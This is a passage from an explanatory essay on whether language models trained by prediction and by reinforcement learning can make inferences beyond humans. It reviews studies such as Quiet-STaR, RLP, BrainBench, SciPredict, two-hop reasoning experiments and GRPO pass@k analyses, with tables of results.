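|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the p-value correctly | 60% | 4.09 | 3.07 |
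| Recalls which p-values are common | 2% | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Repeats the paragraph | 1% | 0 | −1.02 |
| Makes a slip in the calculation | 0.5% | −0.69 | −1.72 |

Training makes the correct calculation more probable and the other thoughts less probable, including the one that helped slightly. The average saving is 1.02 nats. If the model averaged its four predictions before scoring, "0.013" would have a probability of 16 percent and the saving would be 2.77 nats, so the average reward understates how much thinking can help.

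The model writes each thought from the context alone, so a thought can't add information about the next token that the context lacks. Thinking can therefore lower only the reducible loss. If it lowers the average loss on unseen text by 0.2 nats per token, at least 0.2 nats of the original loss was reducible. This bound requires no extrapolation, unlike a fitted floor. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) note in *Quiet-STaR* that a model that already predicted text perfectly would gain nothing from thinking.

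### Short thoughts after every token

Zelikman and colleagues continued training Mistral 7B, a base model, on a collection of technical web pages and, in a separate run, on C4. The model wrote a short thought after every token, 16 tokens long in the C4 run, and was rewarded when a thought helped it predict the next few tokens better than its other thoughts at that position did. Thoughts made predictions worse at first, so a small added network set the weights for combining the prediction made after a thought with the one made without it. Without this network, the model learned to ignore its thoughts.

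On average, thinking barely improved token prediction. Most tokens were unaffected, but predictions improved substantially for a small fraction of hard ones. The researchers plotted this distribution but gave no figure for the fraction. On a sample page, thoughts helped most where the model had to recall something relevant, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. They also made some other tokens there harder to predict.

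Without any training on the questions, the model also improved from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on grade-school mathematics problems and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on commonsense questions. Training on C4 gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent. This fits the researchers' expectation that technical pages contain more tokens that reasoning helps predict. But a thought of 16 tokens is too short for a long inference, so the small average gain is weak evidence about the gains possible with longer reasoning.

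### Long thoughts and exact guesses

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. They used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, and trained only on positions where a smaller model estimated high entropy. At each of these positions, the model wrote eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens, each ending in a guess at what came next. A guess that matched the text exactly earned a reward of 1, and any other guess earned 0.

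The table shows the percentage of correct guesses on held-out text from the same collection. Each column includes the tokens in the columns to its right.

| Model and method | Entropy above 0.5 | Entropy above 1.0 | Entropy above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, immediate prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

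Before training, reasoning didn't help with this task, partly because the instructions didn't make the task clear to the model. Rewording them alone could double its initial score. After training, reasoning beat immediate prediction by only 3 to 4 percentage points, enough to match the immediate predictions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Of every 100 of the most uncertain tokens, the trained model got about 3 more right and still missed 76. Those 76 could be free choices of wording or inferences the model couldn't make.

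Some of the gain may also come from familiarity with competition solutions, because the original model had no extra training on them. The gain also can't be converted into nats, because a model can earn the most reward possible without learning the probability of each token. After "The food was", for example, it can do so by always guessing "delicious", even if it doesn't know that "bland" comes next a quarter of the time.

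Dong and colleagues fitted accuracy against computing power with a power law plus a constant, where the constant is the accuracy after unlimited training. The fit was close, but it used only six checkpoints from one training run, so the constant is even harder to trust than a fitted loss floor.

For a passage about the length of vectors that broke off after "we can go over some", the model's thoughts covered "examples", "steps" and "methods", then the headings on the page and whether the next token began with a space. Any reader could reason about a writer's habits this way. Training still helped on problems with definite answers, raising the score from 68.9 to 71.1 percent on a broad set of difficult multiple-choice questions and from 51.2 to 56.3 percent on a smaller set of checkable questions. Continued next-token training on the same mathematics text cut the score on the smaller set to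 10.7 percent.

### Rewarding the fall in loss

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) used the reduction in loss itself as the reward, and started from models without strong reasoning training. They made the immediate prediction with a running average of the model's recent weights, because they expected a frozen model to soon become too easy to beat and an exact copy of the current model to drive the reward towards zero. They scored one randomly chosen token per document, with 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.

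The loss of the base model Qwen3-1.7B fell 19 percent on a collection of reasoning questions, from 1.06 to 0.86 nats per token, and 15 percent on Wikipedia text, from 1.77 to 1.50. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the drops to the model's thoughts, but they don't make clear whether the trained model wrote thoughts during this test, and they don't report its loss without them. They also trained on the reasoning questions in some runs, and the base model had probably seen much of Wikipedia.

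If thinking did reduce loss on Wikipedia by 0.27 nats per token, that is about 0.06 nats per byte, roughly the gap between Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the recent web pages described earlier. A small model may therefore be using thoughts to recover what larger models predict immediately. A test on a strong base model would be more informative. The best-fit floor for those web pages is only about 0.07 nats per token below the DeepSeek model's loss, so if thinking reduced that loss by 0.27 nats, the floor would be too high.

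The study doesn't break the saving down by token. The average saving of 0.27 nats could come from about one token in seven saving 2 nats and the rest saving nothing.

The next table gives average scores on the same set of mathematics and science tests. Fine-tuning here means training on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checked answers.

| Model | Original | After RLP | Original, then fine-tuning | RLP, then fine-tuning |
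|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.3 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.1 |

The lead in percentage points shrank with later training, from 18.5 to 2.8 for the larger model, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. Fine-tuning would apparently have taught that model most of what it learned from thinking about corpus text.

### The price of a predicted token

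In one set of runs, Qwen3-1.7B processed 170 million tokens of text in 200 batches of 512 documents. One token per document was scored, so only about 100,000 tokens produced a reward. The researchers estimate that this took as much computation as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, or nearly 60,000 tokens for each one scored. They consider this an overestimate because generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one.

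With that much computation, the average test score rose from 34.2 to 43.4 percent on the best corpus. Ordinary training on 6 billion tokens of the same corpus reached 38.0 percent, so thinking was a better use of computation for these tests. But an inference that comes up at one token in 100,000 would have been scored about once in the whole run, so rare inferences cannot explain the gain. It must come from reasoning habits that help much more often.

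A model can't feasibly think before every token. Writing one 2,048-token thought for each token of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 30,000 trillion tokens, or 2,000 times the corpus. A developer has to choose where the model should think, which again requires sorting tokens. The entropy filter used by Dong and colleagues would select "compared" as readily as "0.013". Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the model predict where a thought will help, and expect this to be harder than judging a thought after writing it.

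Short thoughts may also be worse than none. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues varied the maximum thought length, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 11.5 percent with 64 tokens, 24.7 with 512, 38.9 with 1,024 and 42.2 with 2,048, compared with 34.0 before training. Raising the limit to 4,096 left the average unchanged. This is evidence that a small model stops benefiting from longer thoughts on these tests, but a stronger reasoner might still benefit.

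### Whole sentences and hidden reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had models predict a whole sentence. The reward was 1 if a second model judged that the prediction meant the same as the real text, and 0 otherwise. This removes much of the noise from free choices of wording, since "compared with" and "versus" count as the same answer. However, the reward depends on another model's judgment and no longer measures loss. For Qwen3-4B, which had already received some training in following instructions, scores rose from 31.3 to 39.4 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 20.6 to 27.2 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition.

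*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) combines imitation with reward. On half of the corpus, the model learns by next-token prediction from thoughts that a stronger teacher model has added to the text. On the other half, it writes its own thoughts before predicting how each passage continues, and reinforcement learning favours the useful ones. Imitation gives the model good thoughts to start from, so some of the gain comes from the teacher's reasoning.

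Two other methods try to keep the benefit without writing out the thoughts. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages of increasing difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning to move it back to ordinary next-token prediction. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies the corpus reward to looped models, which run the same layers several times over their internal state before predicting. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes the aim as compressing the reasoning into fewer loops and calls reinforcement signals during pretraining a "nascent thread". If such methods work well, models could make inferences in their immediate predictions that now need a long written thought, and they would use much less computation per token.

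### A bound that depends on the thinker

The measured reduction in loss is only what this model could achieve with these thoughts. A small model's 2,048 tokens of reasoning don't help it predict a coin toss or a token that would take a week's work to predict. The measured reduction is therefore a lower bound on the reducible loss. A stronger reasoner could raise this bound, but these experiments don't show by how much.

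None of the studies compared the thoughts with human reasoning either. In the published examples, the model recalls a theorem, guesses at a page's layout or plans the next sentence of a news story, all of which a competent reader can do. The guessing games described earlier don't provide this comparison, because even the most persistent players spent only about half a minute on each token. A fair comparison would give specialists the tokens on which thinking helped most, with pen and paper and several hours to work. Tokens that the model predicted and the specialists could not would be candidates for superhuman inference, once memorised passages had been ruled out.

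### Reinforcement learning with the corpus as judge

*RLP* is a form of reinforcement learning, because the gradient acts only on the model's own thoughts and the objective contains no next-token loss. But it scores those thoughts by how well they help predict ordinary text, the same target as in pretraining, so Millidge's objection to pretraining still applies. On the forum post that gives 17 × 24 as 418, a thought that correctly calculates 408 scores badly, while one that anticipates the writer's mistake scores well.

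With this method, the corpus no longer has to contain the steps of an inference, only its outcome, because the model invents the steps itself. On Yudkowsky's page of products, a thought that found the prime factors would earn a large reward even if nobody had ever written out that calculation.

As in other reinforcement learning, the model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn. With 16 attempts per token, a model that factors a product once in a thousand attempts would find the factors at about one position in 60.

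## What models trained only on prediction can infer that people cannot

A low loss doesn't show which ability produced it, so some researchers give models and people the same problems and compare the answers. A model that did better than the people would show that pretraining teaches superhuman inference if it had no other training, its training data didn't contain the answers, and the people included the best-placed experts with plenty of time. Few tests come close to meeting all three conditions.

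A model can also outdo people by knowing more, having read far more than anyone could, or by working through a longer chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Yudkowsky's factoring problem requires a long chain of dependent steps, while recognising Addison's disease from the patient's forum post mostly requires broad knowledge.

### Working out who wrote a text

Models could plausibly develop superhuman inference on ordinary tokens by combining faint cues about the writer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested a related skill on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. Team members read each profile and inferred up to eight traits, including age, location, occupation and income. On the 1,066 labels they felt fairly sure of, GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent of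 the time. Llama-2 scored 51 percent with 7 billion parameters and 66 percent with 70 billion.

This design can't show that a model surpasses people, because the model is scored against human labels. Whenever GPT-4 correctly inferred something the labelers had missed, its answer was marked wrong. A second labeler repeated about a quarter of the work and matched 222 of 246 original labels, or 90 percent, so GPT-4 did nearly as well as another person would have.

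GPT-4 did so with less information. The labelers could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web for the harder traits, while GPT-4 had only the comments. The labelers had needed the forum's name for 51 labels, and GPT-4 inferred many of these from the text alone. This is the study's best evidence that a model can infer more than people, but the labelers were computer scientists, who may know little about regional slang.

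Most of GPT-4's advantage seems to come from broad knowledge. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. Anyone who knows this can make the inference in one step. The labelers' difficulty ratings also suggest this. On five of the traits, GPT-4 scored 84 percent on labels at the fourth of five difficulty levels, which often required a web search, and 78 percent at the third, which required more reasoning.

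Staab and colleagues also had GPT-4 guess the sex of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each, using a dataset with known answers. It was right 90 percent of the time. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition scored 82 percent on a different sample from the same source. This task is closer to combining many weak cues, but the study reports no human score for it. GPT-4 was also trained further after pretraining, and the Reddit test prompted it to explain its reasoning, so neither result isolates what it learned in pretraining.

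Newer work has moved from inferring traits to identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) built an agent with internet access that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users with high precision. They estimate that a dedicated human investigator would need hours to do the same, which suggests that the agent's advantage is speed and cost, since a person could also identify the users. The agent also relied on web search, so its success is little evidence of what a model trained only on prediction can infer.

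### Picking the real result of a neuroscience study

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a clean test with a benchmark called BrainBench. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience*. They changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase, but kept the background and methods the same. The task was to pick the real abstract.

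The 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, were right 63.4 percent of the time. Among the fifth who rated themselves most expert on each item, accuracy was 66.2 percent. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 percent, and each beat the human average.

Luo and colleagues measured each model's loss on both versions and counted the version with the lower loss as its choice, so the models didn't have to answer a question or write anything. Pretraining lowers this same loss. Base models also did better than the same models after further training for conversation, so later training can't explain the result.

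The models could have done well on BrainBench by memorising it. Luo and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's loss on a passage with the passage's size after ordinary file compression, since a model has probably memorised text that compresses badly but has a low loss. They found signs of memorisation for the Gettysburg Address but not for BrainBench. This check is weak, because the measure also failed to separate scientific articles that certain models had trained on from articles they had not. As a better check, they trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

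The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between versions, so they were using the rest of the abstract, not only any unnatural wording left by the people who altered it. But the rest of the abstract may also have contained hints, because the original authors knew their result when they wrote the opening. For example, they may have introduced a brain region because it turned out to matter. The experts saw the same hints, so using them better is also an advantage over people, but it is an advantage in inferring what authors know from what they write.

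A reader who remembers more of the literature could open up a gap this large without making any one inference that an expert couldn't. Suppose a reader has several independent clues about a result, each right 55 percent of the time, and goes with the majority. With 11 clues the reader is right 63 percent of the time, close to the experts' score, and with 79 clues about 81 percent, close to the models' score. Real findings are not independent, so the calculation is only an illustration.

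Other results fit this explanation. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Training one of them further on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised its score by 3 percent. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about seven years to read that much. Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting neuroscience depends more on "many noisy intertwined signals" than on deduction.

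*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up, found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. A model that reads backward sees the results before the methods, so it has to judge how probable the methods are given the results, instead of predicting results from methods as a scientist would. The researchers conclude that language models learn patterns whether or not the input has the structure of human language.

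BrainBench also indicates how little a superhuman score can reduce loss. A calibrated predictor that is always 81.4 percent sure of its choice has an average loss of 0.69 bits per abstract, against 0.95 bits at 63.4 percent. The models' lead over the experts therefore reduces loss by roughly a quarter of a bit on an abstract of perhaps 300 tokens, or about 0.0006 nats per token, and only on this kind of text. Pretraining evidently taught this ability despite the tiny direct reward, probably because the same knowledge helps to predict the rest of a neuroscience paper.

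This is the strongest case for superhuman prediction from pretraining alone, but it does not meet the strict definition. The experts answered an online study, and a specialist who spent a week researching each abstract might have done as well as the models.

### Predicting experiments across the sciences

A larger test in April 2026 gave less favorable results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, later than the training data of the models tested. Each question describes the set-up and the measurements and asks for the outcome. About 40 percent are multiple choice, 32 percent need an answer in words, and 28 percent need a number within a range that experts considered acceptable.

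Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20 percent. These scores are low, since random guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone, which have three or four options each, would earn 10 to 13 percent. The models' lead is slight at most, because the highest score is the best of fifteen and sampling error on 405 questions is about two points.

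The experts were better than the models at judging when their own predictions were right. They rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on questions they rated impossible to about 80 percent on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of their stated confidence. It did rise with the experts' ratings, but models that could infer what experts cannot should have done well on the questions the experts rated impossible to predict.

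Differences in the tasks and models may explain why models beat experts so clearly on BrainBench but not on SciPredict. BrainBench offers two finished abstracts, one of them real, so there is little to get wrong except the result. SciPredict mostly requires predicting an outcome from scratch, without an original abstract whose opening contains hints. It also tested systems such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had extensive training after pretraining, and had them state their answers. Luo and colleagues argue that asking a model in words can give less reliable judgments than comparing the probabilities it assigns. They found that those probabilities tracked accuracy on BrainBench, so the SciPredict models may have had information that their stated confidence didn't reflect. Scoring base models by their loss on SciPredict's multiple-choice options would help to separate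 these explanations. Stronger systems have also appeared since the test.

### Two facts in one pass

The same models that know so much of the literature do surprisingly badly when they must combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Someone who knows that Ana's closest friend is Boris, and that Boris was born in May, can immediately say what month Ana's closest friend was born in. A model has to identify Boris and then recall his birth month in a single pass through its layers.

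This is hard to test with ordinary text, because a model may have read the combined fact somewhere. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other details, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of all these people. For some people, the training text also included combined statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. They then briefly trained the models to answer questions. The table shows how often the models answered two-step questions correctly. The middle column covers people who appeared in combined statements, except in the first row, and the last column covers people who never did.

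| Combined statements in pretraining | People eligible for them | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 1% |
| Friend named in the statement | 2% | 2% |
| Friend left unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in prose and as structured data | 76% | 1% |

Without combined statements, the models recalled single facts at least 93 percent of the time but almost never combined two of them. With combined statements, they could answer new questions about the people those statements mentioned but never learned a general method that worked for others. Statements that named the friend did not help by themselves, presumably because the name reduced the task to a single lookup. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1 or 2 percent in every condition. Increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference without combined statements.

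These are very small models learning invented facts, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long real documents, where related facts appear together, would provide the missing practice. But *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on made-up facts, the models failed to combine two of them, but they could combine a made-up fact with one they had already learned from ordinary text. Familiar facts seem to be easier to combine, perhaps because they appeared in many contexts in the training data.

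The architecture may be part of the cause. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which a model often retrieves the intermediate name correctly, but its later layers fail to use it. More layers would leave room for more steps, but training would still have to teach each combination. Karmim and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to chain *k* steps silently, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with *k*. If every extra step took ten times as much data, a chain of five would need 10,000 times as much as one step.

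These results weaken the earlier suggestion that ordinary text could teach demanding inference through its common steps, since the models knew both facts and still couldn't combine them in one pass. They provide little evidence about reasoning over facts in the prompt, where Karmim and colleagues note that the failure doesn't generally appear.

### Direct prediction against written steps

Christiano asked whether a model predicts better directly or by continuing the writing of a person who reasons step by step. Written reasoning is usually more accurate on problems that need several dependent steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared the two on 25 tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

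| Model | Direct answer | Written steps first | Direct prompt after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

For the last column, the researchers changed the model's internal state once, at the last token of the prompt, before it began its answer. The model then wrote only a tenth as much as it did when reasoning in full. The researchers built a separate adjustment for each question, using internal states from the model's own written reasoning on that question, sorted by whether each state led to the right answer. The adjustment therefore contains information from both the reasoning and the answer key, so the result doesn't establish that the model already knew the answers. The result shows that a suitable starting state exists, but not that the model could find it unaided.

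Mehrafarin and Konstas note that written reasoning steps lower accuracy on some tasks. In SciPredict, background knowledge from human experts raised accuracy by about 3 points, but most models did worse when they first wrote out their own. The models introduced misleading assumptions and then relied on them.

This fits Christiano's guess that each route would be better at something. Direct prediction can draw on many weak associations at once, most of which nobody would think to write down. Written steps let a model use intermediate results that it can't carry through a single pass. If that guess is right, pretraining's clearest advantage over people is breadth, and its depth depends heavily on working in written steps, which people already do and the model can imitate.

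The comparison is indirect, because the evidence for each route comes from different models and tasks. Many developers also train models to write out their reasoning after pretraining, which gives the written-reasoning route an advantage that Christiano's question did not include. A fairer test would run one base model on BrainBench twice, once by comparing its loss on the two abstracts and once after it continued a neuroscientist's notes weighing them. Luo and colleagues expect written reasoning not to improve the score, since the notes would leave out most of the faint signals.

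## Reinforcement learning on checked answers

When a model is rewarded for predicting corpus text, its thoughts are still judged by how well they help it predict what the author wrote. In most reinforcement learning on reasoning, a program checks the final answer instead. The model doesn't have to match any existing text, so it can reason in any way that leads to the correct answer.

### From answers to weight changes

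The training repeats five steps:

1. Choose a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with test cases.
2. Have the model write several separate solutions, including its reasoning.
3. Give each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.
4. Compare each reward with the others in the group.
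5. Raise the probability of every token in the better solutions and lower the probability of every token in the worse ones.

The most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the comparison in step 4 with a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The table shows the advantages in a group of 16 solutions.

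| Correct solutions | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

In pretraining, each example pushes up the score of the token the author wrote by 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses the token, and the push is 1 − q times the solution's advantage, so a negative advantage pushes the score down.

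*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so individual steps are not credited separately. If a solution has nine sound steps and an error in the tenth, training makes all ten less probable. Training works only because sound steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and this difference adds up over many attempts.

### The same rare inference in both kinds of training

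In the earlier illustration, a difficult inference came up at one token in 100,000 and accounted for about 0.03 percent of the reducible loss. A developer with a supply of checkable problems that need this inference can make it as common in training as they like. Suppose eight of the 32 problems in each batch need it, and the model attempts each problem 16 times. A quarter of the 512 rewards then depend on the inference, which no longer competes with spelling, style and birthdays for the model's capacity.

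The noise doesn't shrink nearly as much. If each solution is 10,000 tokens long, the batch has about 5 million tokens, and only 128 of them are decisive. That is one in 40,000, close to the rate in the corpus. In a single batch, the gradients from the other tokens can therefore still swamp those from the decisive ones, as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning is also much weaker than pretraining when the model has barely begun to learn. The next table compares the push from a corpus that states the right step, which is 1 − p, with the average push from a checked answer, which is p × (1 − p) before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Here p is the chance that the model makes the inference, and the table assumes that a solution succeeds exactly when the model does so.

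| Chance of making the inference | Push when the corpus states the step | Average push from a checked answer | Chance of any success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In pretraining, the model learns most where it is most wrong, because the text supplies the right step, but with checked answers it learns nothing from a problem until it finds that step itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the formula for the advantage. If all the solutions in a group fail, every reward and the average are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A problem that the model always solves also contributes nothing.

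### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the best-known demonstration of the method. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It skipped the usual first stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried.

The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic. A rule-based program gave equal weight to two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 solutions each, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions and 1.6 passes through some 208,000 questions.

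DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students who did well in an earlier round. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent with self-consistency decoding, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. During training, the model wrote longer solutions and more often went back to check an earlier step.

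The result is good evidence that this training produces large gains on problems that need many dependent steps, where pretraining seemed weakest. It isn't superhuman inference in the strict sense, because strong mathematicians with plenty of time can solve AIME problems, even though the average contestant scored far lower than the model.

The result doesn't show where the ability came from, because the base model already solved some of the problems. If the model could solve a training question once in 1,000 attempts, it would have about a 2.5 percent chance of solving it during training, which made 16 attempts per question on each of 1.6 passes. Most of the training signal therefore came from questions that the model could already solve occasionally. Practice on those could have helped it solve harder ones later in the run.

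### What base models solve when they can keep trying

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems or only solve the same ones more often. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning had added new abilities, the trained model should still outperform the base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

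In mathematics, the researchers compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B, with versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with diagrams.

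Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 80 percent of the time and the second 0.1 percent of the time.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained model | 40% | 61% |

In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, the share of training problems that the model solved on one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

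A model given many attempts can find the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries 64 percent of the time. The researchers therefore read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems that it got right less than 5 percent of the time, and to five of six AIME problems. This is reassuring, but six problems is a very small sample.

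The researchers also tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions probabilities similar to those of its own most typical solutions. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

If the result holds generally, reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that the model already learned in pretraining, and the pressure toward those abilities comes from text prediction. But a model that finds a solution once in 500 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt, so reinforcement learning that makes it succeed on most attempts is still a large practical gain.

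### Finishing in time and making fewer mistakes

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong on a single attempt before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Before that training, the model could already solve all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting answers properly, although longer training modestly improved reasoning. These problems are easy, so the results are weak evidence about the hardest reasoning.

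Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Unlike most of those Yue and colleagues tested, these starting models could already reason at length. Every test of such a model sets a limit on how many tokens it can write, and Yang split each gain in the score into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the gain from reaching an answer before the limit.
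- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often once the model has answered.
- **Reach** is the gain from problems that the starting model answered wrongly on all eight attempts, minus the same quantity with the two models swapped.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. The starting model could often make up the difference with a higher limit. On one group of problems where the trained model finished more often, it scored 68 percent with a limit of 4,000 tokens, while the starting model scored 44 percent. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting model scored 80 percent on the same problems.

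Where the starting model nearly always finished, most of the gain came from reliability. Reliability rose in all 16 such models on physics problems, by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of four test sets. Yang resampled or read the answers to 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5 percent of those problems still counted as new.

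This supports Yue and colleagues, though eight attempts are too few to be a strict test of whether the starting model lacks an ability. The main physics set also leaves out problems that the base model in one of Yang's experiments never solved, which limits how many newly solvable problems could appear. Yang checked the effect of this filtering on 671 unfiltered problems.

### New skills from old steps

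One reply to Yue and colleagues is that a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at each step of a long problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time, and so completes a five-step solution on 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 70 percent, the model completes the solution on 0.7⁵, or 17 percent, of attempts.

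They tested this with four invented systems of calculation, such as a simplified cipher machine and sequences of knitting instructions. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on problems with a single operation, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of the test problems 128 times in a row. After training, they could solve 22.6 percent of those problems at least one time in eight, and they succeeded on about 60 percent of attempts at this newly solvable group. Some skills that the models had already mastered got worse, especially in Llama and Gemma.

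Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. At a success rate of 0.24 percent, it has a 27 percent chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 92 percent chance within 1,024. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions on some problems, so by their standard the base model could already solve this problem.

The gain from more reliable steps, shown earlier for a 20-step inference, is much larger on longer chains. If errors are independent, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 percent takes the success rate on a 100-step chain from one in about 38,000 to 37 percent. A model that can write down every step could therefore complete chains too long for any person to follow, even if a person could take each individual step.

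*Composition-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second problem used the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69 percent right, compared with 40 percent when trained on single problems. A 14-billion-parameter model got 80 percent, compared with 70 percent.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a number game in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Trained models could handle more numbers and different expression shapes than they had practised on. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones, and they continued to struggle with expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

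### Starting from zero successes

The strongest reply to Yue and colleagues involves problems that the model never solves at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted the puzzle game Manufactoria, in which players build a factory that sorts robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a text notation for the solutions and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the model's training data. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle.

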